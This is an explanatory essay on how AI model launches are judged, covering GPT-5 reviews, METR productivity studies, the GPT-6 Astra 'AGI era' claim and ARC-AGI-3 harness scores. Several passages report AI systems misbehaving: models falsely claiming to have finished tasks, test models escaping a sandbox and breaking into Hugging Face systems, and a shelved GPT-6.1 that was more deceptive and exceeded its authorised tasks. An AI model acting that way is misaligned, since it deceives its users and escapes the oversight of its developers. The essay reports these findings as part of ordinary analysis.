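Willison had used GPT-5 every day for two weeks before the launch and called it "my new favorite model". He did not consider it a dramatic leap, but he said it "rarely screws up", and he never felt the need to retry a question on a rival model. He had not noticed a single hallucination (a confident false statement about the world). When readers objected, he added that he avoids questions that tend to cause hallucinations, such as asking for citations from a model that cannot search the web. His review is therefore a good guide to what a skilled user could get from GPT-5, but not to what a beginner would get.

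Programmers were the most enthusiastic group, though they did not all agree. A week after the release, CNBC's *GPT-5's rollout fell flat for consumers* (2025) reported that the coding companies Cursor, Vercel and Factory had made GPT-5 the default in some of their products. Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, thought OpenAI had "at least caught up" with Anthropic's Claude, which had been far ahead in coding. Aaron Levie, who runs the document storage company Box, called GPT-5 a breakthrough for long, logic-heavy documents such as hundred-page leases. But the developer Mckay Wrigley thought Anthropic's coding tool was still clearly the best, and Shipper also preferred it.

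Usage grew quickly as well. OpenAI told reporters that traffic on its API, which developers use to build its models into their own software, had doubled within 24 hours. An unnamed source told CNBC that coding and agent work had more than doubled within a week and use for reasoning had risen more than eightfold. Ramp's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* (2025), which draws on the finance company's own customers, found that OpenAI gained business subscribers faster than any other AI company that August.

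These figures are evidence against the idea that GPT-5 was a flop, since companies do not usually rebuild products around a model that cannot do the work. But they measure value for money as much as ability. GPT-5 cost developers $1.25 per million tokens of input, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15, and Factory's chief executive said his customers cared mostly about price. Some of the praise also came from business partners. Cursor's chief executive appeared on OpenAI's livestream, and Factory had worked closely with OpenAI before the launch.

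### How much a viral error can show

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out. If each of them asked one question a week and GPT-5 answered 99.9% of the questions well, it would still give 700,000 bad answers a week. A few dozen of the funniest would be enough to fill social media feeds, and people rarely post routine correct answers. A collection of viral errors therefore looks much the same whether a model fails once in ten questions or once in a thousand.

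The questions are also atypical. Many people ask about letters in fruit names because earlier models got those questions wrong, so they are looking for failures. To estimate average ability, a tester would need to ask a random sample of ordinary questions and count both good and bad answers.

OpenAI had done something like this, using prompts representative of ChatGPT's real traffic. With web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and with reasoning on they were about 80% less likely than o3's. Both figures are relative to older models, so readers can't work out from them how often GPT-5 was wrong. The launch post did give an absolute rate for deception, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model had not finished. About one in 50 of GPT-5's responses with reasoning on (2.1%) was deceptive, down from 4.8% for o3. This is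 a real improvement, but the rate is still too high for an expert whom clients need to trust.

Viral errors are better evidence against a sweeping claim than about a model's average performance. If someone says that a model is an expert in *anything*, one repeatable failure shows that the claim is not literally true. The errors also help people judge when to rely on the model. We can safely assume that a person who solves competition mathematics problems can subtract 5.11 from 5.9. That assumption failed for GPT-5, so its successes on hard questions were less reassuring than a person's would be.

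Launch demonstrations, like viral errors, are selected examples, but here the company chooses the successes. It can also make a model look better in other ways, some of which involve no dishonesty.

### Editing

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video in which Gemini appears to watch a person draw a duck, shuffle cups and play rock, paper, scissors, commenting aloud as they do. Google made the video by giving the model still images from the footage and written prompts, then editing the results into what looked like a live conversation. A note with the video disclosed that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but it did not mention the still images or written prompts, which were described elsewhere.

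Google maintained that the prompts and answers were real, and its developer blog showed how the team had obtained them. For rock, paper, scissors, someone had chosen three images of a hand and added a hint that it was a game. Gemini recognised the game, which was a fair achievement in 2023, but a person had picked out the three moments that mattered, and doing that from a stream of video is a large part of understanding what someone is doing. Viewers came to believe that they would soon be able to chat with Gemini about whatever they pointed their camera at. They could within two years, but the video was still a misleading demonstration of the model Google had at the time.

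### Chosen tasks

A video can mislead without any tricks if the company chose the task. In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer, with videos of it fixing bugs and working on a paid job from a freelancing site. Answer.AI, a small research company, later gave Devin 20 tasks, mostly from its own work, and published the results in January 2025. Devin succeeded at 3, failed at 14 and had unclear results on 3. The testers found no pattern they could have used to predict which tasks would work.

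Three successes in 20 tasks are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%, and another company's tasks might have suited Devin better. But Cognition itself had reported at the launch that Devin resolved about 14% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified comes. The tasks were different, so the close match with Answer.AI's 15% is partly luck, but the benchmark score still gave a much better idea of what to expect than the videos did. The score was a record at the time, though it looks less impressive than a video of a finished job.

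### A product that differs from the tested system

OpenAI ran all the tests in its GPT-5 launch post at "high" reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model work longer before it answers. Under the results, OpenAI noted that effort can vary in ChatGPT and that "high" was the most a user might get. Most ChatGPT users got less, because the router sent most questions to the fast model and free users had to wait up to a few days for full reasoning.

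In the chart with the faulty bars, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified with reasoning and 52.8% without it. This 22-point difference between two settings of a product with a single name is larger than the gap between many successive models.

The router also helps explain why the reviews disagreed so sharply. Developers who used the API bypassed it. They chose one of three sizes of GPT-5 and one of four levels of reasoning effort, and got the same combination every time. The programmers who praised GPT-5 and the people who laughed at its spelling were often using different systems, so both could be right.

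Testing a model at its best setting is reasonable, because customers want to know what it can do when the answer matters, and OpenAI disclosed the setting. The problem is that the scores were an upper bound, while the post advertised expert-level intelligence "in everyone's hands", and people on the free plan had no reason to read a methodology note. OpenAI attached a similar note to Astra's scores a year later.

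### Users misjudge their own gains

Hands-on use avoids all of these problems, but only if people can tell how much a model is helping them. The best evidence that they often can't comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who had each worked on a large open-source project for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

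The researchers measured the effect as the percentage change in average completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

A negative *S* would mean that AI saved time. Adjusted for task difficulty, *S* was +19%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it. The programmers had expected 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed that AI had cut the time to about 80. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine learning specialists 62.

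The estimate of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers' misjudgment is more certain, because even if the slowdown was only 2%, their impression of a 20% saving was wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

They made this mistake even though they had recorded their own times. The likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a programmer who spends two hours on a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they got the effect of AI backwards. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which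 may have made the work seem quicker, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence for that explanation unclear.

The slowdown in the trial may not apply to programmers in general, because the participants knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and reviewers held contributions to high standards. The researchers thought the same tools might save a lot of time on a new project or on unfamiliar code. They also had early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation or tests. That would count as a success in a demonstration, but a programmer would still have to add the missing parts.

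The slowdown finding is also out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the researchers do not trust either figure because too many people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some programmers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

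Both kinds of selection removed the cases where AI was likely to help most, so the true saving was probably larger than the estimates. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. People's reluctance to give up AI is also some evidence that it helps. It is not conclusive, since the programmers in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time, but refusing paid work is stronger evidence than a favourable survey answer.

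METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the same people said their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Someone might use it to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they would never have bothered to build it. Launch demonstrations show speed best, so people who judge a new model by how fast it produces something will tend to overrate it.

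Even the lower figures may be too high. Of the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions, METR could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. The researchers weakly favour the explanation that their colleagues knew about the earlier trial and lowered their own estimates in response, possibly by too much.

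## How was the claim that GPT-6 Astra opened the "AGI era" received?

Greg Brockman's remarks at the Astra briefing on September 3, 2026 persuaded few of the researchers and journalists who responded to them. Some thought he was wrong, and others thought the label "AGI" no longer meant enough to argue about. Hardly any disputed that the model was a big advance.

### What Brockman said

Brockman made the claim at several strengths. The strongest was "For me personally, I do think we're there", quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). He also made the weaker claim that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he added it would be reasonable to call Astra the first model of that era. He closed the briefing with an unhedged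 "Welcome to the AGI era".

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. This used to be a legal question, because an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made AGI a contractual trigger. Brockman did not say that it was. He answered that the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Altman had also described his own February claim as "spiritual".

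Siegler predicted that every headline would use the closing line, and those in Axios and TechRepublic did. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) presents Brockman's claim as a flat assertion, while Android Authority told readers that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI and that one of its founders personally thought "we're there". Android Authority's version is more accurate, but Brockman must have expected some outlets to report his claim as a flat assertion.

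### An arrival that people date afterwards

Brockman gave a fuller version of his argument in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He said that people define AGI differently, and that progress looks like a smooth exponential from a distance and a series of separate breakthroughs close up. He thought most people's threshold would be crossed around the time of the interview, perhaps with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

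That range allows that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, may already have been AGI. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, against the 99.9% that OpenAI reported for Astra. If Sol may have qualified, then AGI can't require a high score on that test, even though Astra's score was the most celebrated number of the launch.

The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that goes on learning. Altman had raised the same objection to calling GPT-5 AGI. Brockman replied that what matters is a system's ability to learn from its user and adapt, whether by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself. He found it "quite amazing" how far the models had come by using notes. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search its earlier work when its context fills up. At launch this was an experimental feature that users had to switch on.

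People disagree about whether notes count as learning, and the answer affects the verdict on Astra. Notes are a good way to keep facts and decisions, such as why an attempted repair failed. They are a poorer substitute for practice, since someone who has only read a perfect description of how to ride a bicycle still can't ride one. If most expertise consists of facts and decisions that can be written down, Astra has gone a long way towards meeting Altman's old objection. If most of it requires practice, Astra has mostly worked around the objection.

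*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) offered the most sympathetic reading of the word "era". Bauschard, who writes about education, compared Astra with the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones. On that reading, Brockman was making a historical claim, not saying that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. The comparison helps defend "Welcome to the AGI era", but because the first smartphone was already a smartphone, it doesn't help defend "we're there".

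Brockman's prediction about most people's threshold for AGI is easier to check than the rest of his argument. A polling company could ask the same sample of people each year whether AGI exists, without first defining it. A large majority saying yes would show that his prediction about public opinion was right, but not that AGI exists.

### What OpenAI put in writing

OpenAI didn't claim in its launch post that GPT-6 Astra opened the "AGI era". The closest statement in the post is from Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation, who wrote, "The story is: end of one era, start of another." His comment appears in the section on scientific discovery and doesn't mention AGI.

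The Stratechery interviewer remarked that the announcement was more matter-of-fact than those of OpenAI's competitors. Brockman was pleased that he had noticed, and said the team spends a lot of time on how to present its work, including whether to describe a model as a person or a tool. The difference between the sober post and the bold briefing was therefore probably deliberate, although nobody at OpenAI has said so.

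Altman had very recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, Information Age reported, yet the other of OpenAI's two most senior people used the term to welcome reporters to a new age. This is awkward for a company whose stated mission is to make AGI benefit humanity. Siegler noticed that both were nonetheless already describing the launch as a moment that people would look back on.

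TechRepublic pointed out that the launch post also gave no score for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. OpenAI's president therefore made a claim about AGI without a score from the test that comes closest to OpenAI's definition, though the missing score doesn't count against the other results.

Brockman put most weight on computer use, the model's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this, Astra scored 72.6%, against 65.7% for Sol and 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A lead of 2.4 percentage points over a rival's existing model is weak evidence that Astra began a new era. Astra was further ahead on some other tests, including AutomationBench, where it scored 41.4% and the best Claude model 31.4%. But Forlini noted that Anthropic had offered a test version of computer use since 2024.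 If this ability marks the start of the AGI era, the era probably began at another company before September 3.

### Who agreed and who didn't

There is still a decent case for what Brockman said. He told Stratechery that for about two years AI systems could work only with software that had a specially written connector, and much software had none. A model that can use a screen and a mouse can attempt almost anything an office worker does at a desk. That makes it more general, and generality is part of what "AGI" means. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it learned new games efficiently as well as winning them. With its new result about prime numbers, Astra has done well at office work, unfamiliar puzzles and mathematical research. Many people who used the term AGI ten years ago would have said that qualified.

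Jensen Huang of Nvidia broadly accepted the claim, writing on Monday, September 7 that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, noted that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come. TechSpot made the connection more bluntly in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false. The bigger problem is that he had told Lex Fridman in March, six months before Astra came out, that "we've achieved AGI", and if that was true, AGI did not arrive in September.

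Brockman and OpenAI both relied on ARC Prize's benchmark. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize foundation called Astra a "meaningful step change" and the best model the foundation had tested, and wrote that it had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. On its website, the foundation added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". These statements are consistent, but people who read only OpenAI's post saw the praise without the caveat. Astra also scored much lower in the foundation's standard harness.

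Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if people failed to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. This was a prediction rather than a test result, but the record of earlier models supports it. Anyone with a subscription could test it by comparing Astra with a child.

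Such a failure would disprove the claim under Demis Hassabis's standard, which requires every human cognitive ability, but it would hardly matter under OpenAI's charter, because nobody pays for most of the things that eight-year-olds find easy. Walsh was arguing against a stronger claim than Brockman needs to make, though Brockman had invited this by not saying which definition he meant.

Rebecca Johnson, who had objected to OpenAI's definitions, also rejected the claim. She argued that the hype "moves far too quickly" from results on particular tests to a new era, which is fair. She also said that Astra has not achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

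Even long-standing sceptics of AI seem to have found recent models impressive. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, said that no one denied how incredible the demonstrations were, "Not even Gary Marcus!" This is Alberto's description of Marcus, not Marcus's own statement about Astra. Someone can also admire a demonstration and still think it silly to call the model AGI.

### Those who thought the word no longer mattered

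Several writers declined to argue about whether Astra qualified as AGI. Siegler, the least patient of them, thought Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become, and was disappointed that OpenAI was so flippant about it. He expected the declaration to add to a growing public backlash, because people would hear that the world had changed overnight and then find that their computers still couldn't handle a task like getting his mother home from the airport.

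Siegler thought another detail from the briefing was arguably far more important. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that Astra was the company's first release for which earlier models had played a significant role in supervising the training. Siegler saw this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. If that process speeds up, the date when somebody first said "AGI" will seem unimportant. But helping to supervise another model's training is far from a process that runs by itself, and Clark didn't say how much of the supervision the earlier models had done.

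Alberto complained that Astra was "too good" on paper. By his account, the launch post was OpenAI's most liked ever, and the model had scored so high on several of the tests people still took seriously that they were no longer useful. He compared asking how good it was with asking whether a chess program could beat Magnus Carlsen, which free phone apps can now do. He argued that the only benchmark left was its effect on the real world, and asked whether Astra would raise global GDP by 5% or 10% that year, or write a passable literary essay.

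Alberto also gives the best objection to his own test. He thinks institutions change slowly and people take in new ideas slowly, so "the world moves at the speed of meat". If so, GDP might stay about the same for several years whether a new model was brilliant or mediocre. Economic growth is therefore a bad measure of what a model released last week can do, though it is a reasonable measure of what AI has done for people so far.

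Bauschard called Astra "Proto-AGI". He saw major progress in computer use, rapid learning and persistent reasoning, but no proof of open-ended invention, superiority at most economically valuable work, or robust human-level intelligence across real life. He argued that schools couldn't wait for the question to be settled, because a system that doesn't meet some philosophers' definitions of AGI can still make a good deal of homework pointless. TechRepublic similarly suggested that the label would matter less than how much organisations let systems like Astra do. This is sensible advice for a school or a business, but the label isn't harmless, since headlines about AGI also influence how much people are willing to trust a model with.

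### The first people to use it

Most of these opinions came from people who had not yet used Astra, and Alberto said he was waiting for OpenAI to open it to the public. The people who had used it by launch day were mostly OpenAI's staff, business partners and invited testers.

The partners OpenAI chose to quote in its launch post were all positive. Cognition, the maker of Devin, praised Astra's computer use and writing, and found its reports on software tests clearer and more concise. The trading firm Jane Street said Astra's code needed less reworking, and the video company Higgsfield AI said Astra used up to 20% fewer tokens than other models on creative work. These comments are useful for choosing between models, but none of them compares Astra with a person.

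The AI engineering newsletter Latent Space published a much more detailed account. Its writers had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical jobs. They concluded that it belonged to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". Astra helped choose and train models, labelled data, read logs, and fixed and restarted its own runs. One main agent often managed 20 to 50 others and stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. Their projects included using Astra to replace four software services they had been paying for, and to train a program to play a board game with far more legal moves than Go.

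The testers' account is the best evidence in the early reception that Astra is strong at long, unattended work. It is more informative than a launch demonstration because the testers used real tasks that they chose themselves. The clips in OpenAI's post were edited excerpts, and Forlini described the video shown to reporters as seamless but staged.

But Latent Space reported what had worked without counting the failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate. One of the projects, a replacement for the code-hosting site GitHub and the web-hosting service Vercel, was "incomplete but functional", and the missing parts could be trivial or could be most of the work. The testers were also experts who knew what to ask for and could tell when an answer was wrong. They said they wrote about Astra rather than its rivals because OpenAI had been the most generous with trial limits. They expected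 the same methods to work with other leading models of late 2026, so their praise for Astra, though high, does not set it apart as the start of an era.

Their estimate that Astra costs $6 an hour also needs some care. It comes from the speed they observed and the highest price for output:

$$33 \text{ tokens per second} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times \frac{\$50}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} \approx \$5.94 \text{ per hour}$$

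That is the output cost of one agent. A team of 20 to 50 running at the same speed would cost roughly $120 to $300 an hour, plus the cost of the text the agents read. This may still be cheap for the amount of work done. One reader commented that a fairer comparison would use the cost of reliably finished work, including the time people spend checking it.

An ordinary customer would struggle to repeat the experiment. At OpenAI's list prices, 20 billion tokens cost $200,000 if they are all uncached input and $1 million if all output, with separate rates for cached text. ChatGPT subscribers' use of Astra counted towards their existing limits. OpenAI left Astra off by default on Enterprise plans, so an administrator had to switch it on. Customers also got a more restricted model than the one behind some of the launch scores. OpenAI ran its headline hacking tests without the safeguards it applies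 in production, and the released version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

By early October, attention had moved from demonstrations to reliability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores came more from heavy prompt optimisation than from general intelligence. OpenAI disputes this in its footnotes, at least for ARC-AGI-3, where it says it changed two general settings that were not aimed at the benchmark.

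### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

Some reporters at the briefing cared more about who had checked Astra than what to call it. In July, OpenAI models being tested had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin stressed that the American government's review of Astra was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. When reporters pressed Brockman on what the American review involved, he declined to elaborate, saying he didn't want to misstate anything.

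OpenAI presented Astra as its most aligned model, the one most likely to do what its users intend. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, while Sol without its usual safeguards did so in 48%. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". TechRepublic also quotes him as saying that OpenAI would hold back from training larger models if it could no longer monitor them well enough.

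On September 28, less than four weeks after the briefing, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, an area where OpenAI had reported great improvement in Astra.

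The decision bears on the charter's definition, which requires "highly autonomous" systems, because a company can't leave a model to work alone if the model lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. It doesn't show that Brockman was wrong about Astra's abilities, since a very capable model can also be dishonest. In the same answer in which he told Stratechery that the AGI era had begun, Brockman said that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development", and within a month they had stopped a release.

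OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

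## How could Astra score both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test?

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The model, the hidden games and the scoring formula were the same, but one harness let Astra remember much more of what it had already worked out. Both scores are genuine, and which one matters depends on whether one counts memory as part of the model or as outside help.

### Games without instructions

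ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On every turn the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and then sees what changed. Nothing happens between turns, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the designers relied only on ideas people have without being taught, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and the fact that some things move with a purpose. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". The first level of each game works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The developers also ran up to a million random moves on each game to make sure that luck alone wouldn't get anyone past the tutorial. Earlier ARC tests, including the one o3 became known for, used static puzzles with worked examples.

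Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize keeps 55 others hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 hidden for its competition. Both Astra scores come from the set for commercial models, which the foundation calls "semi-private" because the games pass through the model company's servers. The companies agree not to keep the data.

### What the human baseline means

Roughly 500 members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. They had one attempt at each game and earned $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed it, which is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. Most individuals can't solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one of the public games, but only two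 of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this because one person's lucky early guess could set the standard for everyone.

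Since the baseline leaves out people who failed, a typical participant would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Even Astra's lower score of 62.7% may be better than an average participant's. The comparison is loose because the hidden games differ in difficulty from the public ones. ARC Prize's paper says the hidden games are harder, but its current testing policy says the public ones are.

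### How the scoring works

The formula for a single level, from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, is:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human baseline actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

Suppose the baseline for a level is 30 actions. A model that needs 40 scores (30/40)², or about 56%, and one that needs 60 scores 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because a model that used twice as many actions as a person would otherwise score 50%. For a model that needs only 15 actions, the formula gives 400%, but ARC Prize caps the score for a level at 115% so that one shortcut can't make up for many failures.

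Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, and a model that completes only the first four can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 66.7%. The final score is the average across all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points.

A model could score about 63% by completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in 63% of the games and completing no levels in the rest. Astra's Standard score of 62.7% was probably closer to the second case. ARC Prize had expected models to need to explore far more than people even when they won, but it now finds that once a leading model understands a game, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

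### The two harnesses

In the Standard harness, Astra replies to each picture with an action and optional notes. The notes carry over to the next turn, but the private reasoning behind them does not. It is a little like a game in which a new player takes over after every move, with only the previous players' notes to go on.

Astra took good notes, using a shorthand it invented for each game to record objects, rules and unfinished plans. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

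The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces the older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. These are the main results, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

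| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,100) | 98.4% ($19,300) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different effort settings, but this explains little of the gap, since Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize runs each test once, so small differences in the right-hand column may be noise. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels in the adapter run at maximum effort.

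Reasoning effort affected Astra's score greatly in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. This makes sense if Astra had to work the game out again on every turn in the Standard harness but could build on its earlier conclusions with the adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than its best Standard score.

But the last row is puzzling, because with effort set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve. The adapter's treatment of the visible conversation must also help a great deal. It is also odd that "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness. Perhaps, without private reasoning, Astra did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

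The higher-scoring runs also cost less, but even the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. That is about 27 times what ARC Prize paid its human participants, who received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions, not cost, and Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people needed.

### The comparison that spread

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, but Astra was tested with the adapter and Sol in the Standard harness. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra. The footnote mark is a "1" directly before Sol's score, so 7.8% becomes 17.8% in a plain-text copy of the table.

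TNW (2026), the technology site formerly called The Next Web, repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses. It later admitted this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gave the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. Reporters could have got this right at the time, since *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gave both Astra scores on September 3.

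There is a second fair comparison. A Hacker News reader, intenex, called the scorecard "extremely misleading" and quoted OpenAI's own estimate that Sol would score around 30% with the settings used for Astra. Together the four figures show how much the model and the harness each contributed:

| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
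| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Better memory settings raise Sol's score by about 22 points and Astra's by 37. Replacing Sol with Astra raises the score by 55 points in the Standard harness and by about 70 with the better settings. The new model accounts for more of the improvement than the harness does, so TNW's headline goes too far.

The Standard comparison may slightly overstate Astra's lead over Sol. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, and every Astra run cost more than that at list prices. The foundation had also said in the spring that it would enforce a cost limit on each game. If Sol had to stop at such a limit and Astra did not, Astra's bigger budget accounts for some of the 55-point gap, but probably not most of it.

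### How the argument over harnesses began

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, ARC Prize said that official scores would use no special harness, because a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". It had good evidence that harnesses could make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University had built one while looking at three of the public games. It raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another public game, but on a different game Opus scored 0% with or without it. A harness like that contains a lot of its designers' intelligence, which helps only when a new game resembles the ones they designed it for.

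In July, OpenAI raised a different problem, which was that ARC Prize's setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's researchers had been puzzled that Sol could hardly play simple puzzle games when it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. When they let Sol keep its reasoning and turned on compaction, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT and Codex, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

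François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but didn't object to general settings that any developer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's launch table didn't fully do this, because it gave the settings only in a footnote and no cost beside the score.

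That headline shows how easily these scores get mixed up. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the hidden ones.

### The case for each score

The best argument for the adapter is that the human participants could also remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. Most of them would probably have done badly otherwise. ARC Prize aims to test people and models under the same conditions, and the adapter comes closer to that in this respect. It contains no information about the games, and its features are documented and open to any paying developer. Customers who use Astra for long jobs will normally have something similar switched on, so the adapter score is also a better guide to the performance they can expect.

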